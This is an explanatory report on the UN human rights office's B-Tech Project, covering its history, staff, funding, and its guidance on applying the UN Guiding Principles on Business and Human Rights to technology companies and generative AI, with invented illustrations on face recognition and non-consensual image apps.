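# The UN B-Tech Project: applying the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology companies

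## What the B-Tech Project is, how it began, and who runs and pays for it

The B-Tech Project is an initiative of the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which is part of the UN Secretariat. It explains how technology companies, and the governments that regulate them, should apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards from 2011 for preventing and repairing the harm that businesses do to people. OHCHR launched the project in 2019 and runs it from Geneva. The project covers harms that arise when companies build digital technology and when companies, governments or private individuals use it.

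According to OHCHR's own account in UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, the project's staff offer practical guidance, policy recommendations and interpretive advice, and bring companies, civil society groups and policymakers together for consultations. They have no power to investigate a company, rule on a complaint or impose a penalty. The project can change what companies do only if employees take up its guidance, investors press for it, or legislators turn its recommendations into law.

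OHCHR describes the project as an "authoritative and broadly accepted roadmap" for the technology sector, though that authority belongs mainly to the Guiding Principles. In an April 2022 report to the Human Rights Council, the UN body of 47 elected states that adopts resolutions on human rights, OHCHR attributed the Principles' authority to the Council's unanimous endorsement in 2011 and to wide support, including from private companies. The project's papers are OHCHR's interpretation of the Principles, which a company can dispute while still accepting the Principles.

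### The Guiding Principles in outline

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, spent the years from 2005 to 2011 on the work that produced the Guiding Principles. Ruggie (2011), in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, his final report, put them before the Human Rights Council, which endorsed them on 16 June of that year, as UNDP's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) records. There are 31 principles, in three groups that people in the field call pillars:

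- **Protect.** States have a duty to protect people against abuses by third parties, companies among them, through policy, regulation and the courts.
- **Respect.** Companies have a responsibility not to infringe people's rights and to deal with the harms in which they are involved.
- **Remedy.** People whom a company has harmed need some way to have the harm put right, through a court or through another kind of complaint procedure.

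The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are not a treaty and, by their own terms, create no new obligations in international law. States already have binding duties under the human rights treaties they have joined, and the first pillar explains what those duties mean in relation to business. The text also sets an expectation for all companies, whatever their size or sector, which becomes enforceable only if a government writes it into national law or a business partner writes it into a contract.

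Under the second pillar, a company's main responsibility is human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps. The company identifies the harm it is doing or might do to people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on how it is handling the problem. Most large companies already run some kind of risk management, but it usually covers risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad headlines. Human rights due diligence starts from the risk to people, including people who are neither customers nor employees and whose complaints might never harm the company.

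No company can address every harm at once, so the Guiding Principles prioritize the most severe. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to undo. A harm need not score high on all three to be severe. For example, a data leak that exposes a few dozen dissidents to arrest could take priority over a fault that annoys ten million users.

How a company should respond depends on how it is involved. Suppose a company makes software that ranks job applicants. If it uses the software on its own applicants and wrongly screens out older people, it *causes* the harm and should stop and remedy it. If it sells the software to an employer with default settings that it knows will have this effect, it *contributes* to harm that the employer does. It should then end its own contribution, press the employer to address the rest and share in the remedy. If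 the employer misuses a sound product in a way that the maker did nothing to encourage, the maker is still *directly linked* to the harm through its product. It should use what influence it has over the employer, but it need not provide the remedy itself. In the 2022 report, OHCHR summarised the duty to engage in remedy more loosely, as covering harm "in connection with" a business's activities, products or services, which would be a much wider duty for a company whose products do most of their harm when others use them.

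This influence is called leverage, the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A software company may have a lot of leverage, since it can write limits into a licence, withhold updates or close an account. But it may have almost none if, for instance, a copy of the software runs on the customer's own machines. A company that has no leverage and cannot gain any should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

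The Guiding Principles advise governments to use a "smart mix" of national and international, binding and voluntary measures towards business. This means that voluntary initiatives have value but are not enough by themselves. The Principles do not specify the right mix for each industry, and much of the B-Tech Project's work with policymakers tries to determine it for technology.

### From the Tunis consultation to the scoping paper

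By 2019 the Guiding Principles were eight years old, and OHCHR had already published a general guide to the corporate responsibility to respect. Technology companies still lacked a version for their own situation, in which one product can reach a billion people and the seller may know little about what they do with it. OHCHR wrote in the 2022 report that governments' responses to digital technology had tended to be "reactive and ad hoc" and at times overlooked existing standards on corporate responsibility. The report also cites outside demand for the project. The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, convened by the UN Secretary-General, found a critical need for clearer guidance on what to expect of private companies, and the Secretary-General called for work with business, particularly social media companies, to apply the Guiding Principles. That call came in February 2020, when the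 project was already under way, so it can only have strengthened it.

OHCHR first presented a draft scoping paper, a plan of what the project would and would not take on, at a consultation in Tunis in June 2019. On 6 August OHCHR (2019) invited written comments from anyone with an interest and set a deadline of 2 September, which gave respondents just under four weeks. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, in *September 2019* (2019), announced that it had filed its comments on the last day, and its notice lists the four focus areas around which OHCHR had organised the plan:

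1. Human rights risks in business models, meaning harms that follow from how a company makes its money and that better engineering alone would not remove.
2. Human rights due diligence and end use, the second term meaning what customers and users do with a product after its sale or release.
3. Accountability and remedy.
4. The smart mix, here meaning the regulation and policy that suit digital technologies.

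The final version, OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019), came out by 15 November, together with a summary of the comments. In it, OHCHR set the project three aims: to show what responsible conduct looks like in developing, selling and using digital technologies; to help policymakers find a mix of rules and incentives that protects people without hampering the technology's potential benefits; and to "develop workable models for remedy and accountability when harm has occurred". The third aim is the hardest for OHCHR, because it can describe a good complaint procedure in guidance, but only a company, a regulator or a court can operate one.

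OHCHR's *Key takeaways from written submissions received from the open consultation* (2019) summarizes the comments and gives a fair idea of where respondents thought the draft fell short. Many stressed the role of the state, and OHCHR headed this theme with a proposal to make the fourth focus area, on state duties, run through the whole project. Governments buy surveillance tools, order companies to hand over data and run the courts to which victims turn, so the state is involved in each of the other areas too. Treating its duties separately could make the work on business models and due diligence look like a private matter for companies. The final paper fits this view, since its premise is that each specific issue should be examined through all three pillars together.

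Respondents also wanted OHCHR to define the sector and map companies beyond "big tech". This matters for leverage because a well-known platform is only one company in a chain that also includes chip makers, cloud hosts, app developers and resellers, and the company best placed to stop a given misuse may be one the public has never heard of. OHCHR therefore noted that much of the work would have to address these companies' different roles and their opportunities to build and use leverage.

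Many respondents also urged the project to recognise that responsible conduct in technology takes place within a larger political economy with its own logic, and that investors too have a responsibility to respect human rights. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights had asked for more attention to investors, OHCHR listed the point among its main themes, and the project later produced a tool to help institutional investors question technology companies about their business models. Other groups may well have asked for the same thing, so this does not prove that the Alliance's submission led to the tool. The remaining themes in OHCHR's summary were state and non-state complaint procedures, and labour rights.

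OHCHR had started the project on its own initiative, but in 2021 the Human Rights Council, in resolution 47/23, asked OHCHR to hold an expert consultation on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies and to report back. By the time of the resulting report, in April 2022, the project had published its foundational papers, a series on how the three pillars apply to the sector. OHCHR acknowledged that these papers informed much of the report's substance. Because the Council had requested the report, including the small project's guidance in it gave that guidance a better standing with governments, though still no binding force.

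OHCHR wrote in its 2022 report that a growing number of technology companies were publishing human rights policies that explicitly referred to the Guiding Principles. Some companies and investors were asking for more guidance, but "much of the sector" had not engaged with the human rights risks of its activities at all. This is a difficulty for any project that relies on willing participants, because the companies that come to a consultation are likely to be those that already have a policy and someone responsible for it. A published policy also shows only what a company intends to do.

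Since the scoping paper, the project has added work on generative AI, a closed community of practice for large technology companies, public webinars for companies in different regions, the investor tool, a working group on consulting affected people, a programme for Africa, and a guide (the "UNGP compass") to help lawmakers align regulation with the Guiding Principles. It also convenes smaller meetings on single topics. In July 2025 it co-hosted a two-hour roundtable in Geneva on companies' role in setting technical standards (OHCHR, *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting*, 2025). The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This makes it easier for company staff to be frank, but it also means that outsiders cannot hold a company to anything its representative said.

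### Staff

Lene Wendland developed the project and directed it until at least April 2024. The IBA's *Speaker details*, a biography for an International Bar Association conference that month, lists her as Chief of OHCHR's Business and Human Rights Section and includes B-Tech among the projects she directs. She had earlier been on Ruggie's team and contributed to the drafting of the Guiding Principles. She has since left OHCHR. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *International Advisory Network*, an undated list of advisers, describes her as an independent expert who advises companies and civil society organisations, and refers to her OHCHR work in the past tense.

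Nathalie Stadelmann, a human rights officer who joined the section in 2017, has been the project's most visible member of staff below the director. UN Forum on Business and Human Rights' *Nathalie Stadelmann*, her profile for the 2021 forum, lists her as project coordinator, and UN Global Compact's *Nathalie Stadelmann*, an undated speaker profile, lists her as "a project lead". She spoke for the project at a session of the Internet Governance Forum on 26 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025). Both profiles also list secretariat work for two groups of governments, one on transnational corporations and human rights and the other on private military and security companies. Her other work suggests that the project has a smaller full-time staff than its list of activities might imply.

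The third person is Isabel Ebert, whose doctoral research at the University of St. Gallen dealt with the ethics of companies disclosing data to governments. She was academic adviser to the project from 2020 to 2024 and has been a human rights officer there since 2024, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Isabel Ebert*.

None of these biographies names a successor to Wendland as director, and the project may have moved within OHCHR since her time. An internship notice of April 2026, United Nations' *Digital Tech & Human Rights intern*, refers applicants to the B-Tech web page for details of the work. The intern would report to a human rights officer under the chief of a section for digital technology and human rights, which is not the section Wendland led. The notice does not explicitly place B-Tech in this newer section, so it is only weak evidence of a move. OHCHR also has an adviser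 on technology and human rights, Iverna McGowan, a former director at the Centre for Democracy & Technology. Her biography for a data protection conference, CPDP's *Iverna McGowan*, mentions no role in the project.

### Money

OHCHR is funded by its share of the UN's regular budget, which member states pay for, and by voluntary contributions, which come overwhelmingly from governments. The office-wide totals do not show how much of either goes to B-Tech, but they do show the financial conditions in which the project has to work. Readers of the project's guidance might also ask whether the companies it advises pay for the advice, and the history of OHCHR's corporate funding is relevant to that question.

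OHCHR's best-known corporate gift came two years before B-Tech existed. In May 2017 the office announced a five-year partnership with Microsoft, which included a grant of 5 million dollars. Colville and Shamdasani (2017), in *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights & Microsoft*, called this an unprecedented level of support from a private organisation. The announced focus was technology to help OHCHR itself predict, analyse and respond to human rights crises, and did not include guidance for technology companies. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE, *UN urges donors to follow Microsoft's lead*, Peggy Hicks, then OHCHR's head of thematic engagement, expected the partnership to leave the office better placed to respond to new human rights challenges that technology might pose. Her remark is the closest thing to a link with B-Tech and is broad enough to cover it, but it does not show that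 any of the money went to the project.

Spread evenly, the gift of $5 million over five years comes to $1 million a year, or about 0.4 per cent of the $253 million in voluntary donations that OHCHR sought for 2017. An office of that size does not depend on such a grant. The same amount would be a great deal for a project with a handful of staff, so it matters that the gift was announced for another purpose. The partnership overlapped with the project's first three years, so OHCHR was writing guidance for the technology sector while it had a funding agreement with one of the sector's largest companies. Hicks said that the UN had carried out extensive due diligence before it accepted the gift. Other companies had given very little, and the office's head of external relations put private contributions at the time at "close to zero".

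By 2026 the pressing problem was a shortage of money from any source. UN Transcripts' *Launch of the UN Human Rights Report 2025* (2026) records the High Commissioner telling diplomats on 12 June 2026, at the launch of OHCHR's annual report, that the office was in "survival mode". It had raised 262 million dollars in voluntary funds in 2025. For 2026 it had asked for 400 million but was heading for about 50 million less than it raised the year before, little more than half of its request. It had ended the contracts of some 300 staff, or 15 per cent of the workforce. The cuts the High Commissioner listed included monitoring missions and country offices, but she or he did not mention B-Tech. The UN's yearly forum on business and human rights, one of the places where B-Tech presents its work and meets companies, had fewer slots on its agenda in 2025 because of the financial situation, according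 to the notice for OHCHR's *14th United Nations Forum on Business and Human Rights*.

The project was still active in the summer of 2026. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that OHCHR and three partner organisations held an event in Geneva on 8 July on building human rights into AI products from the design stage, and that a guide to due diligence for individual products was in preparation. Speakers there complained that products often reach African, Asian and Latin American markets after due diligence that took no account of local law, data or labour conditions. The participants from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with its own standards for responsible business, argued that companies already have the due diligence framework they need, and that the problem is consistent implementation and enforcement. B-Tech can help with implementation, but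 enforcement is up to governments.

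## The foundational papers on products and business models

In July 2020 OHCHR published the first of its foundational papers and listed six more to come. It presented the series as a starting point for discussions among companies, investors, governments and civil society, from which practical guidance and tools would follow. In each of the seven planned papers OHCHR took up a different question:

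1. *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (July 2020): what should a company do when the way it makes money creates the risk to people?
2. *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020): why do principles that Ruggie wrote with globalisation in mind also suit fast technological change?
3. *Key characteristics of business respect for human rights* (2020): what does respect for human rights require of a technology company, in its products as well as its own operations?
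4. *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020): how should a company find and rank the harm that others may do with its products?
5. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020): what should it do about the harm it has found?
6. *Paths for Accountability and Remedy in the Technology Industry*: how can people get harm put right? OHCHR split this one into four papers, which came out together in January 2021.
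7. *The State Duty to Protect and Tech*: what should governments do about abuses that involve technology companies? OHCHR published this as *Bridging governance gaps in the age of technology* (2021).

### Harm from what customers do

OHCHR pointed out in its 2022 report to the Human Rights Council that most harm from digital products occurs when people use them. One of its examples is an employer who uses social networking tools to monitor and intimidate staff. The tool's maker may never hear of the case, so it has to anticipate such misuse.

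In its paper on identifying risks, OHCHR asks companies to consider all human rights and every stage from design to licensing and use before focusing on the most severe harms. A company that narrows its attention first will rank only the risks it already had in mind. Technology companies tend to think of privacy and free expression, but in its 2022 report OHCHR added less obvious cases, such as rental platforms that alter a local housing market and so affect the right to an adequate standard of living.

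The company should also talk to outsiders twice, first to inform the ranking and later to explain it. This is probably the easiest part to do badly. Contributors to the 2022 report told OHCHR that companies wear out the same few civil society organisations with repeated requests for input, and that many companies have no direct contact with the groups most at risk in the global South.

What the company does next depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is only linked to it. In the paper on taking action, OHCHR points out that a company can contribute even when a third party uses its product to do the harm. How the company designs, promotes, sells and licenses the product also matters, so it can't claim to be only linked to the harm just because a customer did it. The company can change the design, restrict who buys the product or for what purpose, use its leverage over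 the customer, or stop selling.

### An illustration: face recognition for a police force

The firm, police force and figures in this example are invented. A city police force wants to buy two products from a mid-sized company that makes face recognition software. One is a search tool that compares stills from crime scenes with a database of driving-licence photographs. The other is a set of live cameras that would check everyone crossing the main square, where demonstrations take place, against a watchlist. The country has no specific law on either use, and the police want to run both products on their own servers.

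The firm starts by looking at what has happened elsewhere. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, Ojo's 2026 article for the civil liberties network INCLO, cites fourteen documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. The American Civil Liberties Union compiled the list, and most of the people on it are Black. One of them, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail over a bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The list includes only cases that came to light, so fourteen is a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches the police ran.

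In Myanmar, the government before the 2021 coup justified mass surveillance technology as a way to fight crime, and the technology then strengthened the military junta, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar*. So a firm selling such technology has to consider who might control the police in five years as well as who controls them now.

It arrives at three main risks, with the most severe at the top:

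| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Police use the live cameras to identify peaceful protesters | Grave: people may face arrest, and others stop protesting. Affects thousands. Once the police have the names, nobody can take them back. | Uncertain; depends on who runs the police |
| Police stop or arrest the wrong person after a false match | Grave for some, but affects far fewer people. Release and compensation repair part of it. | Close to certain over a year |
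| Cameras scan everyone who crosses the square | Slight for each person, but affects hundreds of thousands. Deleting the images repairs most of it. | Certain |

Suppose the live cameras scan 40,000 faces a day and wrongly match one in 10,000. That makes 4 false alerts a day, or 1,460 a year. If officers act on one in twenty, they will stop 73 innocent people a year. A better algorithm would reduce the false alerts, and stricter checks by officers would reduce the stops.

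Ranking by likelihood alone would reverse the order in the table. OHCHR's general guide to the corporate responsibility to respect human rights treats likelihood as secondary to severity, so the firm deals with protest surveillance first, even though it may never happen. The Guiding Principles supply criteria for severity but no weights, so someone who gives more weight to months in a cell could reasonably put wrongful arrest first.

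The next step is to determine how the firm is involved in each harm. If it ships the search tool with a low matching threshold, or its sales staff present a match as an identification, it contributes to the wrongful arrests that follow. If it sets a cautious threshold, publishes its error rates for different skin tones and trains the officers, and a detective then ignores the training, it is probably only directly linked to the arrest. The live cameras are harder to defend because the firm knows what happens in that square. If it installs them anyway, it could hardly deny contributing to the tracking of protesters.

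The firm has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It would lose most of that leverage if it installed the software on police servers, but if it runs the search tool as a hosted service, it can read the search logs and close the account. Selling through a reseller would weaken its position, because technology vendors that sell through partners often don't fully know who buys their products or how the buyers use them, according to *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, a brief from the responsible business consultancy BSR.

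The firm declines to sell the live cameras because the worst harm is severe, no law restrains the police, and the firm would have little influence once the system was running. A design change would not help much, because the product's purpose is to pick people out of a crowd.

The firm offers the search tool as a hosted service, with conditions in the contract. The police may not switch it on until a specific law authorises its use, which is the first of INCLO's principles for police use of face recognition. They may not use it to identify or track peaceful protesters, a rule the firm takes from a UN toolkit on policing protests, which Biometric Update covered in *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*. No officer may seek an arrest based only on a match, and an independent auditor reads the logs. If the police refuse these terms, the firm turns down the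 whole deal.

If they accept, OHCHR still expects the firm to repeat its assessment periodically and when circumstances change, for example after a change of government or a request to share the account with the border agency. If the logs then show searches on photographs from a demonstration, the firm suspends the account, presses the police to delete the results, and ends the contract if they won't. Before ending it, the firm considers whether doing so would hurt people, for example because detectives rely on the tool to find missing children. If the firm's own settings contributed to a wrongful arrest, it is responsible for part of the remedy.

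The police could buy the cameras from a less careful rival, so the refusal may protect nobody. This limits what one company can achieve, but it doesn't change that company's responsibilities under the Guiding Principles. A more awkward objection is that a private vendor has no mandate to decide how a public police force works. The firm can answer that it is deciding only what it will sell, and that the legislature remains free to pass the law the firm asks for. The buyer also has duties, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025) devoted a report to states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it.

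### When the business model is the problem

The firm in the example could turn down one order and carry on. If its only customers were police forces with no legal limits, the same analysis would apply to its entire business. The July 2020 paper is about this second kind of case. For the paper, OHCHR drew on an expert meeting at Harvard's Carr Center and on the work of Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles.

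OHCHR divides a business model into three elements, each of which can put people at risk. The *value proposition* is what a company offers and to whom. The *value chain* is how it delivers this and what it relies on, including how it obtains and uses data. The *revenue model* is how it earns money.

In the paper's examples, human rights risks come from different parts of a business model. Social media and search companies depend on advertising, so they design their systems to hold people's attention, which can unintentionally spread inflammatory and abusive content. Gig-work companies' profits depend on large numbers of workers without sick pay or the right to organise, which is a problem in the value chain. Short-term rental platforms offer visitors homes that residents might otherwise live in, and critics blame them for higher rents and a smaller housing stock. Critics of companies that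 sell surveillance tools to security agencies, immigration departments or police object to the choice of customer, which is part of the value proposition.

OHCHR compares these cases to fast fashion. A brand that promises the latest style almost at once and at very low prices locks itself into buying practices that leave its suppliers little room to guarantee basic labour rights. A human rights team can inspect the factories, but it can't change the promise. For the same reason OHCHR addresses the paper to boards, founders and executives, who choose the strategy, and asks them to be ready to do five things:

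1. Review the incentives of top managers and of product, marketing and sales staff, so that preventing harm earns a reward as well as raising revenue.
2. Stress-test the design of their technology, and where necessary improve it, to minimise the risk of severe harm.
3. Examine plans to test products or expand in new markets, where weak legal protection or low digital literacy may make the risks worse.
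4. Work with competitors, customers, civil society and governments on shared standards of conduct and design.
5. Play a constructive part in lawmaking to protect the people whom the business model puts at risk, which includes not lobbying to undermine it.

The fifth point may be the most demanding, because a company can fund a good assessment of its own products while its trade association opposes a law that would make such assessments compulsory.

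OHCHR argues that a company can keep a risky business model if it shows that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent and remedy the harm. If it can't take effective steps within the existing model, the model, or some of its features, must be "adapted or perhaps even transformed", whether by the company alone, by the industry together or through regulation.

Much then depends on what is reasonable, and OHCHR acknowledges in the same paper that companies, investors, governments and civil society still have to agree on what this looks like in practice. Suppose a social network finds that changing its ranking algorithm would halve the spread of incitement to violence but cost 2 per cent of its advertising revenue. Most people would think it reasonable to demand the change. If the change cost 40 per cent, the company would call the demand unreasonable, and the people endangered by the incitement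 could reply that this is when a business model needs transforming. The paper contains no rule for deciding between these positions.

OHCHR also does not name anyone to decide whether a company has met the standard. The company makes the first assessment, even though it is judging its own main source of income, and it can always point to another mitigation still under way. Courts apply vague standards of reasonableness in negligence cases, but they hear both sides, and over time their decisions give companies a fair idea of what counts as reasonable. B-Tech hears no cases, so its standard cannot become more precise in this way.

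There are good reasons not to fix a single threshold. The sector ranges from founders looking for seed money to the largest listed corporations, and OHCHR suggests studying segments such as data brokers, dating apps and cloud services separately. A safeguard for one right can also weaken another. OHCHR mentions anonymous message boards, whose promise of privacy makes it harder to find and remove users who incite violence. And if only one social network gives up attention-driven advertising, it may lose its users to a competitor, which is a strong argument for the industry-wide and regulatory approaches.

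These points explain why OHCHR left the standard open, but they don't make it easier to apply. The paper's more usable proposal is that governments encourage or require boards and executives to identify the human rights risks in their business models and explain what they are doing about them. A regulator can check whether a company has published such an explanation, even if there is no agreement on how much revenue the company should give up.

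### The investor tool of March 2023

Investors can ask the same questions without waiting for a law. During the consultation on the scoping paper, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2019) told OHCHR that some investors were already pressing technology companies and governments by letter. In the business-model paper, OHCHR described investors as having their own human rights responsibilities, which apply before they invest and for as long as they hold a stake. It then published a briefing, *Rights-respecting investment in technology companies*, and, on 10 March 2023, a tool for institutional investors such as pension funds.

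OHCHR developed the questions in the tool with input from investors, companies and civil society. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN B-Tech project launches Institutional Investor Business Model Tool* (2023) gives its two aims: to help investors assess a company's policies and procedures for risks in its business model, and to encourage companies to bring their approach into line with their responsibility to respect human rights. The questions come on "engagement cards", each of which an investor can use by itself. Altiorem's *Human rights risks in tech*, a summary in an online library on sustainable finance, describes cards on these subjects:

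- **Governance.** Do the board and executives actively review the human rights risks in the business model, and act where necessary?
- **Decisions by algorithm.** If the company's success depends on machine learning that makes decisions with a material effect on people's rights, how does it handle the risks?
- **High-risk customers or end users.** What does it do about customers over whom it has little leverage, whether because of the law or because of standard practice in the industry?
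- **Conflict-affected and high-risk areas.** Does it have operating procedures suited to them?
- **Low-leverage sales practices.** Does it sell in ways that leave it with little influence over how customers use the product, and how does it reduce the resulting risk?

A pension fund that owned shares in the face recognition firm could use the card about high-risk customers to question the firm. If the firm replied only that it complied with export law, the fund would learn very little. It would learn more if the firm explained how many sales it had refused and why, what conditions it put in its contracts, and what it did when a customer broke them.

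The investor grades the answers with a simple evaluation framework that comes with the tool. The grade is therefore the investor's judgement of the quality of a company's response. It measures the company's policies, and how well its representatives can explain them, more directly than it measures any change in the harm. A fund that wanted to know whether wrongful arrests had fallen would need evidence from the police or from people who had been arrested. OHCHR expects that regulators, civil society groups and the companies themselves may also use the tool. A regulator with powers to demand documents could test the answers in a way that a shareholder usually can't.

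OHCHR also designed the tool mainly for companies beyond the start-up and early growth stages. In 2020, it had said that it was critically important for venture capital investors to consider human rights before investing, because they help shape a start-up's business model. The tool's main users therefore get involved when the model is already earning money and is harder to change. If the founders have kept most of the votes, as at some of the largest technology companies, outside shareholders can ask every question on the tool's cards and still be outvoted.

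### Complaints, and why courts remain necessary

Due diligence will miss some harms, and the people who suffer them need a remedy. Three of the four papers from January 2021 share the main title *Access to remedy and the technology sector*. One covers basic concepts, another the needs of affected people, and the third the "remedy ecosystem", meaning all the courts, regulators, ombudsmen and company procedures people might turn to. The fourth paper, *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms*, covers complaint systems that companies run themselves.

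OHCHR asks that a company's complaint system cover all the rights the company may affect. A social network that takes complaints only about deleted posts would fall short if its recommendations also exposed people to violence. The system should also meet the eight criteria in the Guiding Principles: it should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, provide lessons from the complaints it receives, and be based on dialogue with the people it serves. OHCHR's separate Accountability and Remedy Project published more detailed guidance in 2020 on how private complaint systems can meet these criteria.

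In the paper on basic concepts, OHCHR takes the view that affected people are the best judges of whether a remedy works. They often don't know which company to approach, because several may have contributed to one product. Some fear for their safety if they complain. OHCHR advises companies not to expect people to describe their grievance in legal terms or as a violation of a particular right. It also recommends some form of independent review of decisions, which makes a grievance system more credible to the people who might use it.

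One reason OHCHR gives for companies to build their own complaint systems is that a company that responds well can often help people faster than anyone else. OHCHR still regards effective courts as a critical part of the wider system of remedies, and the commentary to the Guiding Principles says companies should not use their own procedures to keep people from going to court. A company that hears a complaint about itself is judging its own case. It can correct its product and pay compensation, but it can't compel another company or a public authority to act, and its decisions set no precedent for its competitors.

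Kimberlee Williams's case involved a bank investigator who ran the search, the Maryland police who obtained the warrants, and whichever company supplied the software. The supplier could have reviewed the match, corrected its settings and offered her money, but it could not have released her from jail.

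## Guidance on generative AI and on regulating technology companies

The foundational papers of 2020 and 2021 came out before chatbots and image generators reached the general public. Generative AI models produce text, images or other content on request. The face recognition firm in the earlier example had one customer and a fair idea of what that customer wanted, but a company that develops a generative AI model may have millions of users, as well as business customers who build their own products on the model. OHCHR wrote guidance for this situation in 2023. Around that time, it was also preparing a guide for lawmakers who want to regulate technology companies.

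### The generative AI papers

After six months of research and consultation, OHCHR published three papers on generative AI in November 2023: a main paper on responsible development and deployment, a taxonomy of human rights risks, and an overview of company practice. BSR, Shift and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance whose members include large technology companies, supported the work. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024) describes a summit in Geneva on 30 November where companies, governments, investors and civil society groups discussed the papers.

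UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) gives three headline findings:

1. States and companies should focus on impacts on internationally agreed human rights.
2. The Guiding Principles offer guidance on how to build the several layers of governance needed for companies across the whole value chain, meaning everyone who supplies, builds or uses the technology.
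3. Thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models, the large models on which others build products, gives the rest of the chain an important basis for managing risk.

The first finding is partly about vocabulary. Companies and governments often say they want AI to be "safe" or "ethical". OHCHR prefers to talk about human rights because they direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, come with norms that states have already agreed, and give engineers, officials and campaigners a shared language. A developer might call a chatbot safe because it refuses to explain how to make a weapon, even if it gives women worse career advice than men. That discrimination is a human rights issue whether or not the developer thought of it. But the agreed norms are very general. For example, an engineer cannot work out from the right to privacy how many personal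 photographs a training set may contain.

For the second finding, OHCHR addresses three groups, which come from the OECD's description of the AI value chain. Roehrl (2024), in *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business*, a policy brief for a UN science forum, spells out who belongs in each:

- **Suppliers of AI knowledge and resources** include content creators, data providers, the annotators who label data, hardware makers and companies that run digital infrastructure.
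- **Actors in the AI system's life cycle** plan and design a system, collect and process its data, build and test the model, deploy it or operate it. Companies that distribute open-source software belong here too, as do states and research institutions that do this work.
- **Users and operators** include ordinary businesses, banks and investors, states, and individuals who use AI for private, commercial or research purposes.

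The groups describe roles in producing and using AI, so the same person can have responsibilities and also need protection. For example, an illustrator whose pictures are used to train a model counts as a supplier, even if the illustrator never agreed to supply them.

### How the taxonomy works

The taxonomy covers ten rights, in the order of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The numbers in brackets are the closest articles of the Declaration:

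1. Freedom from physical and psychological harm (3 and 5)
2. Equality before the law and protection against discrimination (7)
3. Privacy (12)
4. Property (17)
5. Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion (18 and 19)
6. Freedom of expression and access to information (19)
7. Taking part in public affairs (21)
8. Work and gaining a living (23)
9. The rights of the child (25)
10. Culture, art and science (27)

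For each right, OHCHR sets out the relevant legal articles and gives real examples of how generative AI can harm it. A product team can start from an example that resembles its product and find the related articles, and a lawyer can start from the articles and find examples.

In a hypothetical case of sexual images made without consent, a man uploads a local councillor's holiday photograph to an app that "undresses" people and posts the result on a social network. Strangers copy it, and she stops attending public meetings.

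This harm falls under several headings. It is psychological, and it also violates her privacy, which in article 12 includes protection against attacks on honour and reputation. It raises a question of equality if the app's users mostly target women, and it has driven her out of public affairs. If she were seventeen, the rights of the child would also apply. A company that treated the case only as a privacy matter might check whether it had obtained the photograph lawfully and overlook the effect on local politics.

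What each company should do again depends on its involvement and its leverage, the two factors in BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a guide that covers the generative AI value chain. In the councillor's case, the answers might look like this:

| Company | Group | Likely involvement | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of scraped training images | Supplier | Contributes if it knowingly included intimate images; otherwise probably directly linked | Remove intimate images and any sexual images of children; tell buyers what the data contains |
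| Cloud host of the app | Supplier | Directly linked, until it learns of the app's purpose and does nothing | Close the account |
| Developer of the image model | Life cycle | Contributes if it released the model without checking for this use; otherwise probably directly linked | Filter the training data, test the model before release, cut off abusive customers |
| Maker of the app | Life cycle | Contributes at the very least | Withdraw the app, delete the images, help pay for the remedy |
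| Fund with a stake in the app maker | User or operator | Directly linked, or contributes if it pressed for growth knowing how the app made money | Press for the app's withdrawal, and consider selling the stake if that fails |

The app maker is the easiest to judge because it sells the harm itself. The model's developer is harder to judge. Like the face recognition firm, it has far more leverage if it runs the product on its own servers. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can retrain a copy to remove the safeguards, so the developer has to act before release.

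This supports OHCHR's third finding. A developer that removes sexual images from the training data makes misuse harder in every app built on the model, including ones it doesn't know about. Companies that build on the model are still responsible under the finding, because the developer can't foresee every use and the app maker may have deliberately undone the developer's precautions.

The social network where the image spread doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups, because it didn't supply or build the image generator and may not have used it. It still has a responsibility under the Guiding Principles for harm linked to its own service, and it can now do more than most of the other companies to help the councillor, by deleting the image and blocking new copies. Such a company could wrongly conclude from the groups that the guidance doesn't apply to it.

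The councillor may also be unable to find out which model the app used, who trained it or what tests the developer ran. Roehrl would address such problems with a convention on AI and large digital projects that gives people rights to information, public participation and access to justice, as the 1998 Aarhus Convention does for environmental decisions. Roehrl supports the B-Tech Project's work but regards such a convention as the main missing piece of AI governance. The Aarhus right to information applies mainly to information held by public authorities, so a new convention would have to go further to give the councillor a right to see a private developer's test results.

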